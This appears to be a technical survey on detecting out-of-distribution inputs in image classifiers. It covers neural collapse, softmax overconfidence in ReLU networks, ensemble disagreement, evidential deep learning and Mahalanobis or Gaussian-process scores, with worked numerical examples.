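### Where unfamiliar inputs land

Suppose an unfamiliar image has the feature −2.5 at both stages, which is 1.5 from the mean of class A. Earlier in training, that distance is half a standard deviation, so the image looks ordinary. Later, it is 15 standard deviations, and any distance score would flag the image. But the extra training may also move the image's feature. If it moves to −4.05, it is again only half a standard deviation from the mean, and the image has collapsed onto class A. NC1 is 0.0003 whether or not the feature moves, because it depends only on the training images.

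Neural collapse therefore does not imply feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs receive familiar features. The theory of neural collapse does not link the two either. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite a proof that the symmetrical arrangement is the only global minimum of the regularised cross-entropy loss in the "unconstrained-features model". This model lets training choose the feature vector of each training image freely, without a network to compute it from the image, so the proof has no consequences for other images.

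New images of familiar classes can also fall outside the clusters. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed neural collapse on its training images but not on its test images. This matters because a detector has to distinguish unfamiliar images from new familiar ones. If the test images of class A had a standard deviation of 1 in the later network, the image at −2.5 would be 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. If those test images were normally distributed, a threshold that flagged the image would also flag about 13% of them.

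Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10, and tracked the average feature vectors of images from two unfamiliar datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-100. As training went on, these averages became closer to perpendicular to the class means. Their detector uses this by measuring how much of a feature vector's length lies in the main directions of the training features. On the ResNet-18, it detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 95.9, compared with 92.1 for the largest softmax probability, and it cut FPR95 from 47% to 20%. It did worse than softmax when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one, with an AUROC of 70.3 compared with 75.4.

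As Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge, a perpendicular average does not guarantee that each unfamiliar image can be told apart from familiar ones. Suppose two class means lie at (−4, 0) and (4, 0), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions. If half of the unfamiliar images land at (−4, 0.1) and the other half at (4, 0.1), their average is (0, 0.1), which is perpendicular to both class means even though every image lies inside a cluster. The AUROC of 95.9 rules out anything this extreme for SVHN, which the angle of the average alone could not do.

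*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) takes the opposing view. It argues that neural collapse compresses most of the features' variation into a few directions, and that this is the root cause of networks' failure to detect simple geometric structures in unfamiliar images. Both papers could be right about different images, since an image stands out unless the compression removes the component of its features outside those few directions.

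### Tighter clusters and better detection

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) describes networks whose layers collapse to different degrees. The encoder, which comes first, is trained with an extra loss term that keeps features spread out. The projector that follows has two layers with weights fixed in the equal-angle arrangement, which encourages collapse.

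They trained three such networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. For detection, they used the energy score, which combines the class outputs before the softmax. To test generalisation, they trained a new classifier on each part's features to recognise the other datasets' classes.

| Network | Part | NC1 | FPR95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 88% | 42% |
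| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65% | 66% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86% | 48% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 70% | 63% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 91% | 53% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83% | 64% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed part was better at detection and worse at generalisation. This can happen because the two tasks need different information. A classifier for new classes has to distinguish one breed of cat from another, but a detector only has to distinguish both breeds from the familiar classes. A layer could give every unfamiliar image the same feature vector and still allow perfect detection, as long as that vector lay far from the training clusters.

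The encoder and projector also differ in depth and training, so collapse may not be the whole cause. Harun and colleagues report two other differences in FPR95 that the degree of collapse, as measured by NC1, can't explain. On VGG17, a one-layer projector had a slightly lower NC1 than the two-layer version (0.375 versus 0.393), but its FPR95 was 87% instead of 65%. Compared with an ordinary ViT-Tiny, their full method lowered FPR95 from 90% to 83% even though NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75.

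With the energy score, an ordinary VGG17 accepted 95% of the unfamiliar images, the same share that random scoring would accept. This result also depends on the choice of score, so it doesn't show how much the features themselves overlapped.

In *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) had earlier found a benefit from a simpler change, dividing each feature vector by its own length during training. This puts all feature vectors on a sphere, where classes can differ only in direction, and brings on neural collapse much sooner.

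In one experiment, researchers trained 15 ResNet-18s with length normalisation on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start, and tested how well feature density separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images. After 60 passes through the training data, the average AUROC was higher than that of the same network without length normalisation after 350 passes, and the worst of the 15 runs was 0.047 better. Accuracy was 0.008 lower. Both sets of networks also used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, so the comparison doesn't cover networks without it.

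As training continues, features tend to collapse further and detection of unfamiliar inputs tends to improve, so it is hard to tell whether one causes the other. Without length normalisation, AUROC rose as the class means approached equal angles, with a correlation of −0.894 between AUROC and the remaining deviation from equal angles. But that correlation disappeared between training passes 150 and 350.

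Haas and colleagues therefore tested collapse directly. They took the 15 networks that had been trained for 50 passes without length normalisation and trained them further on the collapse measures alone, without cross-entropy. Their average AUROC rose by 0.038 in two passes, compared with 0.008 for copies that continued with cross-entropy. The copies' average gain never exceeded 0.017 in 20 passes, so training on the collapse measures did more than speed up the improvement from cross-entropy. After about seven passes, though, nearly all of the networks trained on the collapse measures had fallen below their peak AUROC.

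### When tightening seems to hurt

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, by contrast, adding CenterLoss raised the measure of class compactness from 2.5 to 7.5, while average AUROC fell from 0.9483 to 0.9366. This is a small study by a single author, and it used part of the SVHN data in the calibration step that trains the final scoring function.

Using SVHN for calibration probably doesn't explain the drop. The AUROC also fell from 0.908 to 0.896 on CIFAR-100, which was never used for calibration. When SVHN was left out, the average for the CenterLoss version was 0.9377, almost the same as before.

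Chance is a more serious possibility, because each headline figure comes from a single run. When the author repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The reported drop of 0.0117 is about 1.4 times that standard deviation, and the author did not repeat the version without CenterLoss.

Even if the drop is real, the features may not have lost information. The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from a class mean relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. The author suggests that very tight clusters make this spread hard to estimate reliably. If so, another score might still separate the images well using the same features.

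### What earlier layers keep

Each layer can lose information but not add any, so two inputs that coincide in the last layer may still differ in an earlier one. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem from van Amersfoort and colleagues in which only x₁ affects the label. When they set only a loose limit on how much the layers could stretch their inputs, inputs that differed only in x₂ seemed to coincide in the final features, but an earlier layer still separated them.

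Their method looks for such a layer in a network that someone has already trained. It takes two measurements at each layer:

- The within-class share of the total variance, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_T), where Σ_T is the covariance of all the training features around the overall mean. In the one-feature example above, this share fell from 36% to 0.06%. Jimenez and Katzfuss count a layer as collapsed if the share is below 20%.
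- The accuracy of a classifier that assigns each validation image to the nearest class mean in that layer.

The method selects the most accurate layer that has not collapsed, sometimes combined with its neighbour. It compresses that layer's output into a shorter vector, which it uses to fit a Gaussian distribution for each class to flag unfamiliar inputs and a linear classifier to make the predictions. The original network does not need retraining.

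Jimenez and Katzfuss tested how well pictures of clothing could be detected as unfamiliar using the features of networks trained on handwritten digits, including some deliberately ambiguous digits. For a VGG-16, the AUROC rose from 0.93 with the final features to 1.0 with the intermediate ones. For a ResNet-18, it was 0.99 with either. This is an easy test because clothing and digits look very different, and the ResNet-18 had almost no room to improve.

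They also found that, on familiar images, the calibration error of a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.023 to 0.005. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Accuracy dropped only from 96.0% to 95.8%.

The 20% rule uses lost variation among familiar images as a proxy for feature collapse, but the one-feature example shows that one can occur without the other. The rule also discourages the use of strongly collapsed layers, although such layers detected unfamiliar inputs best in the experiments of Harun and colleagues. It may still work in practice if layers that discard variation within classes also tend to discard signs that an input is unfamiliar.

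Which layer works best also depends on what is unfamiliar about the images. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, adding an early layer to the last one raised the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.916 on SVHN, whose images look very different from those in CIFAR-10. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. These results again come from single runs.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* found similar variation in a vision transformer. Earlier layers were best at detecting textures and corrupted photographs, while the last layer was best for some other datasets. Combining several layers improved the paper's own detector on every dataset tested but made RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, worse in some cases.

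*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that single intermediate layers gave only marginal and inconsistent improvements in zero-shot detection, where a pretrained model receives no training on the familiar classes. The last layer remained the most reliable. One possible reason is that the model never went through a late phase of training that pulls those classes together, so its last layer may have discarded less information.

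### Matching the score to the features

Most of these results can be reconciled if detection depends on where the network places unfamiliar images relative to new images from familiar classes, and on whether the score suits the shape of the clusters. Neural collapse affects both factors but doesn't fully determine them. Tighter clusters help detection as long as unfamiliar images stay outside them, but hurt it if those images are pulled in or the score becomes unreliable.

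The best support for the claim about scores comes from Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who compared 22 scores on networks trained on four datasets of small images. Where collapse was strong, the best scores tended to compare a feature vector with the class means or the boundaries between classes. Where collapse was weaker, the better scores used gradients or the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of the training features.

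The researchers also checked whether the 22 scores ranked similarly on networks with similar collapse measures. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across four training set-ups, and some correlation remained after they controlled for performance on familiar images. Whether a given degree of collapse appears to help or hurt can therefore depend on the score. Collapse measures from VGG-13 helped to choose scores for a ResNet-18, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers they did about as well as a random shortlist.

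The choice of score can't easily explain why tightening the clusters helped in Haas and colleagues' study but hurt in *Don't Collapse Your Features*. Both studies fitted Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and both tested on SVHN. *Don't Collapse Your Features* may have tightened its clusters too far, as Haas and colleagues did when they trained on the collapse measures for too long, or its result may be due to chance. The choice of score also doesn't explain why Harun and colleagues' one-layer and two-layer projectors differed by 22 percentage points in FPR95 despite having nearly the same NC1.

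Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose training networks with controlled degrees of collapse to see whether the best scores change as predicted. Recording where the features of test images and unfamiliar images fall at each degree would also show whether tightening each class's features pulls in those of unfamiliar images.

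## Why softmax confidence does not show what a network has not seen

Even when an unfamiliar input keeps its own distinct features, a softmax output layer can hide the difference. Softmax probabilities compare the training classes with one another, and none of them stands for "something else". Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and let p(x | A) be the density of class A's inputs at x. By Bayes' rule, the exact probability of class A is

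p(A | x) = p(x | A) / (p(x | A) + p(x | B)).

p(A | x) depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so dividing both by a trillion doesn't change it. If the classes are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 1 and −1, their densities at x = 10 are about 10⁻¹⁸ and 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Neither class would realistically produce this input, yet p(A | 10) is 0.999999998. A classifier that used the exact densities would be just as confident, and it would be right about which class is more likely, given that x came from one of them.

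A real network only approximates these probabilities, and training improves the approximation only where there are data. If p* stands for the true label probabilities and p for the network's, the expected cross-entropy is

∫ p(x) [H(p*(·|x)) + KL(p*(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))] dx.

H is the entropy of the true labels, which the network cannot change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the network's probabilities match the true ones. The factor p(x) weights each mismatch by how often such inputs occur. Where p(x) is zero, the network's probabilities do not affect the loss, so its output there depends on how its architecture extends the function it fitted elsewhere.

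### ReLU networks far from the data

The most common architectures become nearly certain far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, t). For almost every input x, the highest softmax probability at the scaled input rx approaches 1 as r goes to infinity.

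The proof uses the fact that each ReLU unit is either off or linear. The units divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and within each region the score of class k is a linear function plus a constant, ⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ. The points rx form a ray from the origin. A ray can't re-enter a convex region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of r it stays in one region for good. In that region, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

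r⟨vₖ − vⱼ, x⟩ + (aₖ − aⱼ).

The gap grows in proportion to r unless the inner product is exactly zero. The logit of the class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ exceeds all the others by a growing margin, so softmax gives that class a probability near 1.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 2), and let the scores be h₁ for class A and 3h₂ for class B. The table covers inputs along the ray through (1, 1).

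| r | Score A | Score B | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | A | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | tie | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | B | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | B | 0.9999992 |

The ray enters its last region at r = 2. Confidence dips while class B catches up, then rises towards 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector vₖ in any region. The small network breaks this condition where both hidden units are off, so along the ray through (−1, −1) both scores stay at zero and the confidence stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues consider such a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and it would affect only inputs in that region. The theorem applies to networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling.

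This can happen without feature collapse. The hidden features are (1, 0) at r = 1 and (10, 8) at r = 10, so a score based on distance between features could easily flag the second input. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant to make a network less confident, only moves the problem to larger r. If we divide the scores in the example by 10, the network reaches the confidence in the last row at r = 73.

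Softmax alone does not cause the failure. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of terms that decay with distance from the training points. Far from those points, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives all classes nearly equal probability.

The theorem's main limitation is that it doesn't directly apply to image classifiers, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so r cannot grow forever. For images, they proposed filling half of each training batch with smoothed noise images, which the original loss did not cover, and adding a loss term that penalises high confidence on them. A stronger version first alters each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel, to make the network as confident as possible. This training also lowered confidence on images from unrelated datasets.

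### What disagreement in an ensemble implies

A second argument, which also applies to bounded inputs, starts from ensembles. Mukhoti and colleagues asked what the members' entropies must look like if an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty well. Here H(x) is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, I(x) is the ensemble's mutual information, and H_w(x) is the entropy of member w's prediction. The average of H_w(x) over the members is H(x) − I(x), by the entropy decomposition.

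Suppose the mutual information at x₁ exceeds that at x₂ by more than δ, while the total entropies differ by at most ε. Subtracting one decomposition from the other gives

E[H_w(x₁) − H_w(x₂)] = [H(x₁) − H(x₂)] − [I(x₁) − I(x₂)] < ε − δ.

The average of H_w(x₁) − H_w(x₂) over the ensemble is below ε − δ, so at least one member must have H_w(x₁) < H_w(x₂) − (δ − ε). If δ is at least ε, any such member gives lower softmax entropy to x₁, the input with more epistemic uncertainty. Someone who had trained only that network and used its softmax entropy to rank the two inputs by epistemic uncertainty would get the order wrong.

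Suppose two networks give a strange image the probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), and both give an ambiguous but familiar image (0.5, 0.5). The entropy of their averaged prediction is the same for both images, but each network's own prediction has only about a twelfth as much entropy for the strange image as for the familiar one.

The condition on total entropy is essential, although Mukhoti and colleagues leave it out when they restate the result in words. Suppose two networks both assign probabilities (1, 0) to a clear, familiar image, but one assigns (0.9, 0.1) to a strange image and the other assigns (0.1, 0.9). The strange image has more mutual information, 0.368 nats versus zero, and each network also gives it higher entropy. The proposition therefore matters mostly when the familiar data include ambiguous cases.

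Researchers trained five softmax networks on one-dimensional data with two labels. The labels were mixed where x was near −4 and near 4, and the interval from −2 to 2 was outside the training distribution. All five networks had high entropy in the mixed regions. Between −2 and 2 they disagreed, and their individual entropies ranged from low to high. The ensemble's total entropy was high both in the mixed regions and between −2 and 2, but its mutual information was high only between −2 and 2.

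The distribution of softmax entropy on SVHN images also differed greatly among 30 wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Yet softmax entropy detected SVHN with an average AUROC of 94.4 in the main tests. Networks can differ this much and still detect SVHN well because AUROC depends only on how each network ranks SVHN images against CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 also has few ambiguous images that could be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. On Dirty-MNIST, which adds many ambiguous examples to a set of handwritten digits, the AUROC against pictures of clothing was only about 84.

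Epistemic uncertainty should also shrink as the training set grows. In an experiment that increased the training set from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, an ensemble's average mutual information on test images fell by almost 90%, from 0.457 to 0.048. The average softmax entropy of a single network stayed in the same range, falling from 0.319 to 0.231 at 20% of the data and then rising to 0.275.

### Why softmax confidence still works moderately well

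Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that softmax confidence usually detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 75 and 99, where around 50 would mean it carried no information about unfamiliarity, and that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. The paper proposes two reasons why softmax confidence does better than chance.

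The first is the arrangement of the classes in feature space. Trained networks tend to have last-layer weight vectors of similar length, spread out at nearly equal angles, much as in neural collapse. This leaves a large region of low confidence between the classes. Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement matters by training a small network on three classes of handwritten digits with its last-layer weights frozen in various positions. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but only the equal-angle weights, and weights that were free to train, gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing.

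The second reason is that a deep network acts as a filter for the features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of them, or contains them in odd combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and less aligned with any class. For weight vectors of length 1, they approximate the confidence as

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

where K is the number of classes and θ is the angle between the feature vector z and the nearest class's weight vector. With ten classes, a vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the length and lowering the cosine to 0.5 reduces it to 0.70.

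This account fits the ReLU theorem. Multiplying an input by a large r lengthens its feature vector, which raises confidence, whereas a photograph of something unfamiliar tends to produce a shorter one. Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional plots mislead because magnifying the data is the most obvious way to create an outlier in two dimensions, and the network has no features to filter there. In another test, they gave a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but resembled digits.

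The filter is unreliable when unfamiliar images contain the features of a training class. ImageNet-O is deliberately hard because its creators chose images that a ResNet-50 had classified confidently even though their classes were new to it. Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 51 for softmax entropy on this dataset with each of three architectures.

Pearce and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the remaining error came from the softmax layer and how much from the features. They trained ResNet-18s on each of five datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data. For each network, they compared softmax entropy with the density of the last-layer features, estimated with a mixture of Gaussians. They attributed the error that density removed to the softmax layer, and the remaining gap between the density score and 100 to overlapping features.

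| Training data | Entropy AUROC | Density AUROC | Attributed to softmax | Attributed to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for the overlap on CIFAR-10, but both the density score and the average require 10.7. Other small mismatches are due to rounding.)

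On average, overlap accounts for more of the error than the softmax layer does. This is true for the three sets of colour images, but the softmax layer accounts for more of the error on the two simplest datasets.

The 7.4 points for overlap are also an upper estimate, because they assume that the fitted density is accurate. Pearce and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning it, but if a better score could separate the same features, part of the 7.4 points would come from the score, not the features. The 4.2 points for extrapolation into regions of high confidence also include cases where familiar images have low confidence because they are ambiguous, which is the problem behind Mukhoti and colleagues' proposition.

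A repeat of the experiment used an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean leaves. Softmax entropy averaged 99.5 and density 100.0. Pretraining may well have reduced the overlap, but these five datasets also look very different from one another, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pearce and colleagues restrict their claims to datasets with little ambiguity and say that softmax partly captures epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues emphasise ambiguous data and note that feature density outperformed softmax in Pearce and colleagues' experiments. Low softmax confidence is therefore some evidence that an input is unfamiliar in ordinary image benchmarks, but the loss does not guarantee this.

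### Networks that output their own epistemic uncertainty

In evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, a network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. For K classes, the parameters are K positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, and their sum is α₀. The mean of the distribution gives class k the probability αₖ/α₀. The output also provides a second quantity, α₀ itself, and a larger α₀ concentrates the distribution around its mean.

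With two classes, Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1) make every pair of probabilities equally plausible, while (50, 50) puts nearly all the weight close to (0.5, 0.5). Both predict even odds, but the first represents ignorance and the second near-certainty that the outcome is a toss-up. A common score called vacuity, K/α₀ (the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters), is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. In principle, one pass through one network could therefore distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

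It is hard to train a network to report its epistemic uncertainty because the training data contain labels, not probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, studied networks that output a Dirichlet distribution and minimise the loss averaged over it. In their simplest example, half of a coin's tosses came up heads and the learner outputs the parameters (c, c). The average cross-entropy is 1 nat for c = 1 and 0.719 for c = 10, and it approaches 0.693 as c grows. The best output is therefore a single point with no epistemic uncertainty, however many tosses the learner has seen. They prove the same for every convex loss, using Jensen's inequality.

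Evidential methods usually counter this with a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, for every training example. For the coin and cross-entropy, the best parameters are then

1 + p/λ and 1 + (1 − p)/λ,

where p is the share of heads. The number of tosses, N, does not appear. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the answer is (6, 6) after ten tosses and still (6, 6) after ten thousand. Bayesian updating from a uniform prior also gives (6, 6) after ten tosses, but (5001, 5001) after ten thousand. Setting λ to 1/N would reproduce the Bayesian answer, but then the person who chooses λ is supplying the uncertainty from outside.

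Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that a large λ stops the distribution from narrowing to the truth, while a small λ removes the uncertainty from the start. They acknowledge that some values in between might be covered by neither theorem. In the coin example with cross-entropy, there are no such values, because every fixed λ above zero stops the narrowing.

Their simulations, which used squared error, look more favourable, but the results depend on λ. With λ = 1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses of a fair coin to 3.2 after 100,000, out of a maximum of about 10. These numbers fit a penalty applied once for the whole dataset instead of once per toss. After 100,000 tosses, the entropy was 1.6 bits with λ = 0.1 and 4.9 with λ = 10.

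Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that a better loss would not solve the problem. Ordinary cross-entropy is strictly proper: reporting one's true probabilities gives a lower expected loss than any other report. No loss can do the same for a distribution Q over probabilities. Someone who believes Q expects each label with its average probability under Q, so the expected loss of any report depends on Q only through that average. The beliefs (1, 1) and (50, 50) have the same average, so any report has the same expected loss under both, and honest reporting cannot be the unique best choice for each.

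Under either of two conditions, the paper's formal theorem also rules out losses that are merely proper, for which an honest report is never worse than another report but may tie with it. This seems too strong, because the squared error of the average prediction meets the first condition and an honest report does minimise it. But this loss does not help in practice, because (1, 1) and (50, 50) always tie. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, and that the prior will then influence how much uncertainty the learner reports.

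### Replies to the criticism

Later work mostly accepts the criticism but disputes how much it matters in practice. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to regression and counts, and concludes that the resulting uncertainty is relative, not absolute. A relative score can still rank inputs, which is all that AUROC measures. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) likewise interprets evidential methods as out-of-distribution detectors. It argues that when these methods succeed, they do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly. It suggests adding uncertainty about the model itself, which requires more computation.

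*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results, openly treats the method as a heuristic. It rewards spread-out distributions and stops training early, before they shrink to a point. This may work, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on when training stops. Evidential networks can also be hard to train. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), their gradients vanish where the network outputs no evidence for any class, so it cannot learn from the examples it most needs.

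In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) defend evidential deep learning with a simpler loss, evaluated only at the Dirichlet mean. They prove that it closely approximates the original loss when α₀ is large. An ordinary softmax classifier then becomes a special case, with αₖ equal to the exponential of class k's score, but this interpretation adds no information. Adding 5 to every score multiplies α₀ by about 148 without changing the probabilities or the cross-entropy, so the loss does not determine α₀.

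Their experiment on recordings of 30 spoken words illustrates this. The researchers measured the uncertainty of each classifier's answers using either the entropy of the predicted probabilities or vacuity, and withheld the most uncertain answers until 99.9% of the rest were correct. They then counted how many of all the recordings the classifier still answered correctly.

| Training | Using entropy | Using vacuity |
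|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with KL penalty | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential without KL penalty | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Evidential with KL penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Plain softmax entropy predicted mistakes best. Vacuity became competitive only with the penalty, as expected if the penalty determines α₀ rather than the labels. Some of these figures varied widely across the five runs. All the recordings came from familiar classes, so the experiment tests whether a score predicts mistakes, not whether it detects unfamiliar inputs.

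Another response is to replace the training objective. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) starts from a measure of how plausible each set of network weights is, and gives each prediction the plausibility of the most plausible weights that produce it. The method therefore does not rely on labels alone to train the network to represent its uncertainty accurately. The paper reports results that match or beat those of other networks that predict distributions over probabilities.

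Evidential training can also help when it includes examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pasted foreign objects into driving scenes and trained a small evidential classifier to separate their features from those of ordinary pixels. Its false-positive rate averaged 2.5% over five benchmarks. The same kind of classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy did consistently worse and was overconfident where training features were scarce. But the classifier receives only the features of a frozen network, so if that network gives an obstacle the same features as the road, the classifier must assign both the same evidence.

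## Distance, density and Gaussian process outputs on collapsed features

An output layer can estimate how unfamiliar an input is, without learning to do so from labels, by measuring where the input's features lie relative to those of the training images. The most common measures are the Mahalanobis distance, a density with one Gaussian per class, and the variance of a Gaussian process. None of them can separate two inputs with identical features. If training has only moved the features closer together without making them identical, how well a measure separates the inputs depends on how it scales distance.

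### From features to a score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the Mahalanobis score as an addition to an already trained network. Their method computes the mean μ_c of each class's training features, and a single covariance matrix Σ_W for the variation around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean,

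M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ_W divides by variance, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training features vary little.

If each class's features follow a Gaussian and all classes share one covariance, Bayes' rule gives exactly softmax probabilities. The expanded squared distance contains the term zᵀΣ_W⁻¹z, which is the same for every class and so cancels in the softmax. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, which grows as z moves away from all the data. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a softmax classifier can be accurate without Gaussian features.

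On a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.9, compared with 89.9 for the largest softmax probability. Lee and colleagues raised this to 98.3 by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that brings the features closer to the nearest class mean, then running the network again. Two images that have collapsed to identical features can respond differently to these shifts, so this version can sometimes separate them. Also combining scores from several layers raised the AUROC to 99.1, but the layer weights came from a detector trained on validation samples.

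Mukhoti and colleagues give each class its own covariance Σ_c and add up the densities,

q(z) = Σ_c q(c) N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where q(c) is the share of training images in class c, and N is the Gaussian density. A low q(z) indicates high epistemic uncertainty. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training set, but there is a lot to estimate. With 512 features, each covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

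A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(z, z′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two feature vectors vary together. A common choice is

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 when they are much farther apart than the length scale ℓ. Let K hold the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, k* the similarities between a new input and the training inputs, and σ² the noise variance. After training on outputs y, the prediction for the new input has

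mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = 1 − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

Far from the data, k* is close to zero, so the mean is close to 0 and the variance close to 1, their values before training. With a single training point and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance is 1 − k²/1.01. A house number whose features are far from that point gets a variance near 1, but one whose features have collapsed onto it gets 0.0099, the same as the training point itself.

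*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Popescu, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) sets out two conditions from earlier work by Liu and colleagues: the output must respond to distance, and distances between features must reflect distances between inputs. A Gaussian process meets the first condition but can't make f meet the second.

### Compressed and erased directions

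Suppose a network has two features, and the training images of its only class have mean (0, 0). The first feature has a standard deviation of 1. Training has made the second nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An unfamiliar image has the features (0.5, 0.08). The table compares this with two cases where the second feature is exactly zero for every training image. In those cases the covariance has no inverse, so the calculation uses a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variance.

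| Second feature | Training spread | Value for the unfamiliar image | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 8.0 |
| Erased for all inputs | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant only in training | 0 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the Euclidean distance does not single out the image, because about 61% of familiar images lie farther from the mean. Rescaling by the spread recovers the compressed direction, so the image stands out clearly. In the second case, no rescaling can help, because f has removed the difference.

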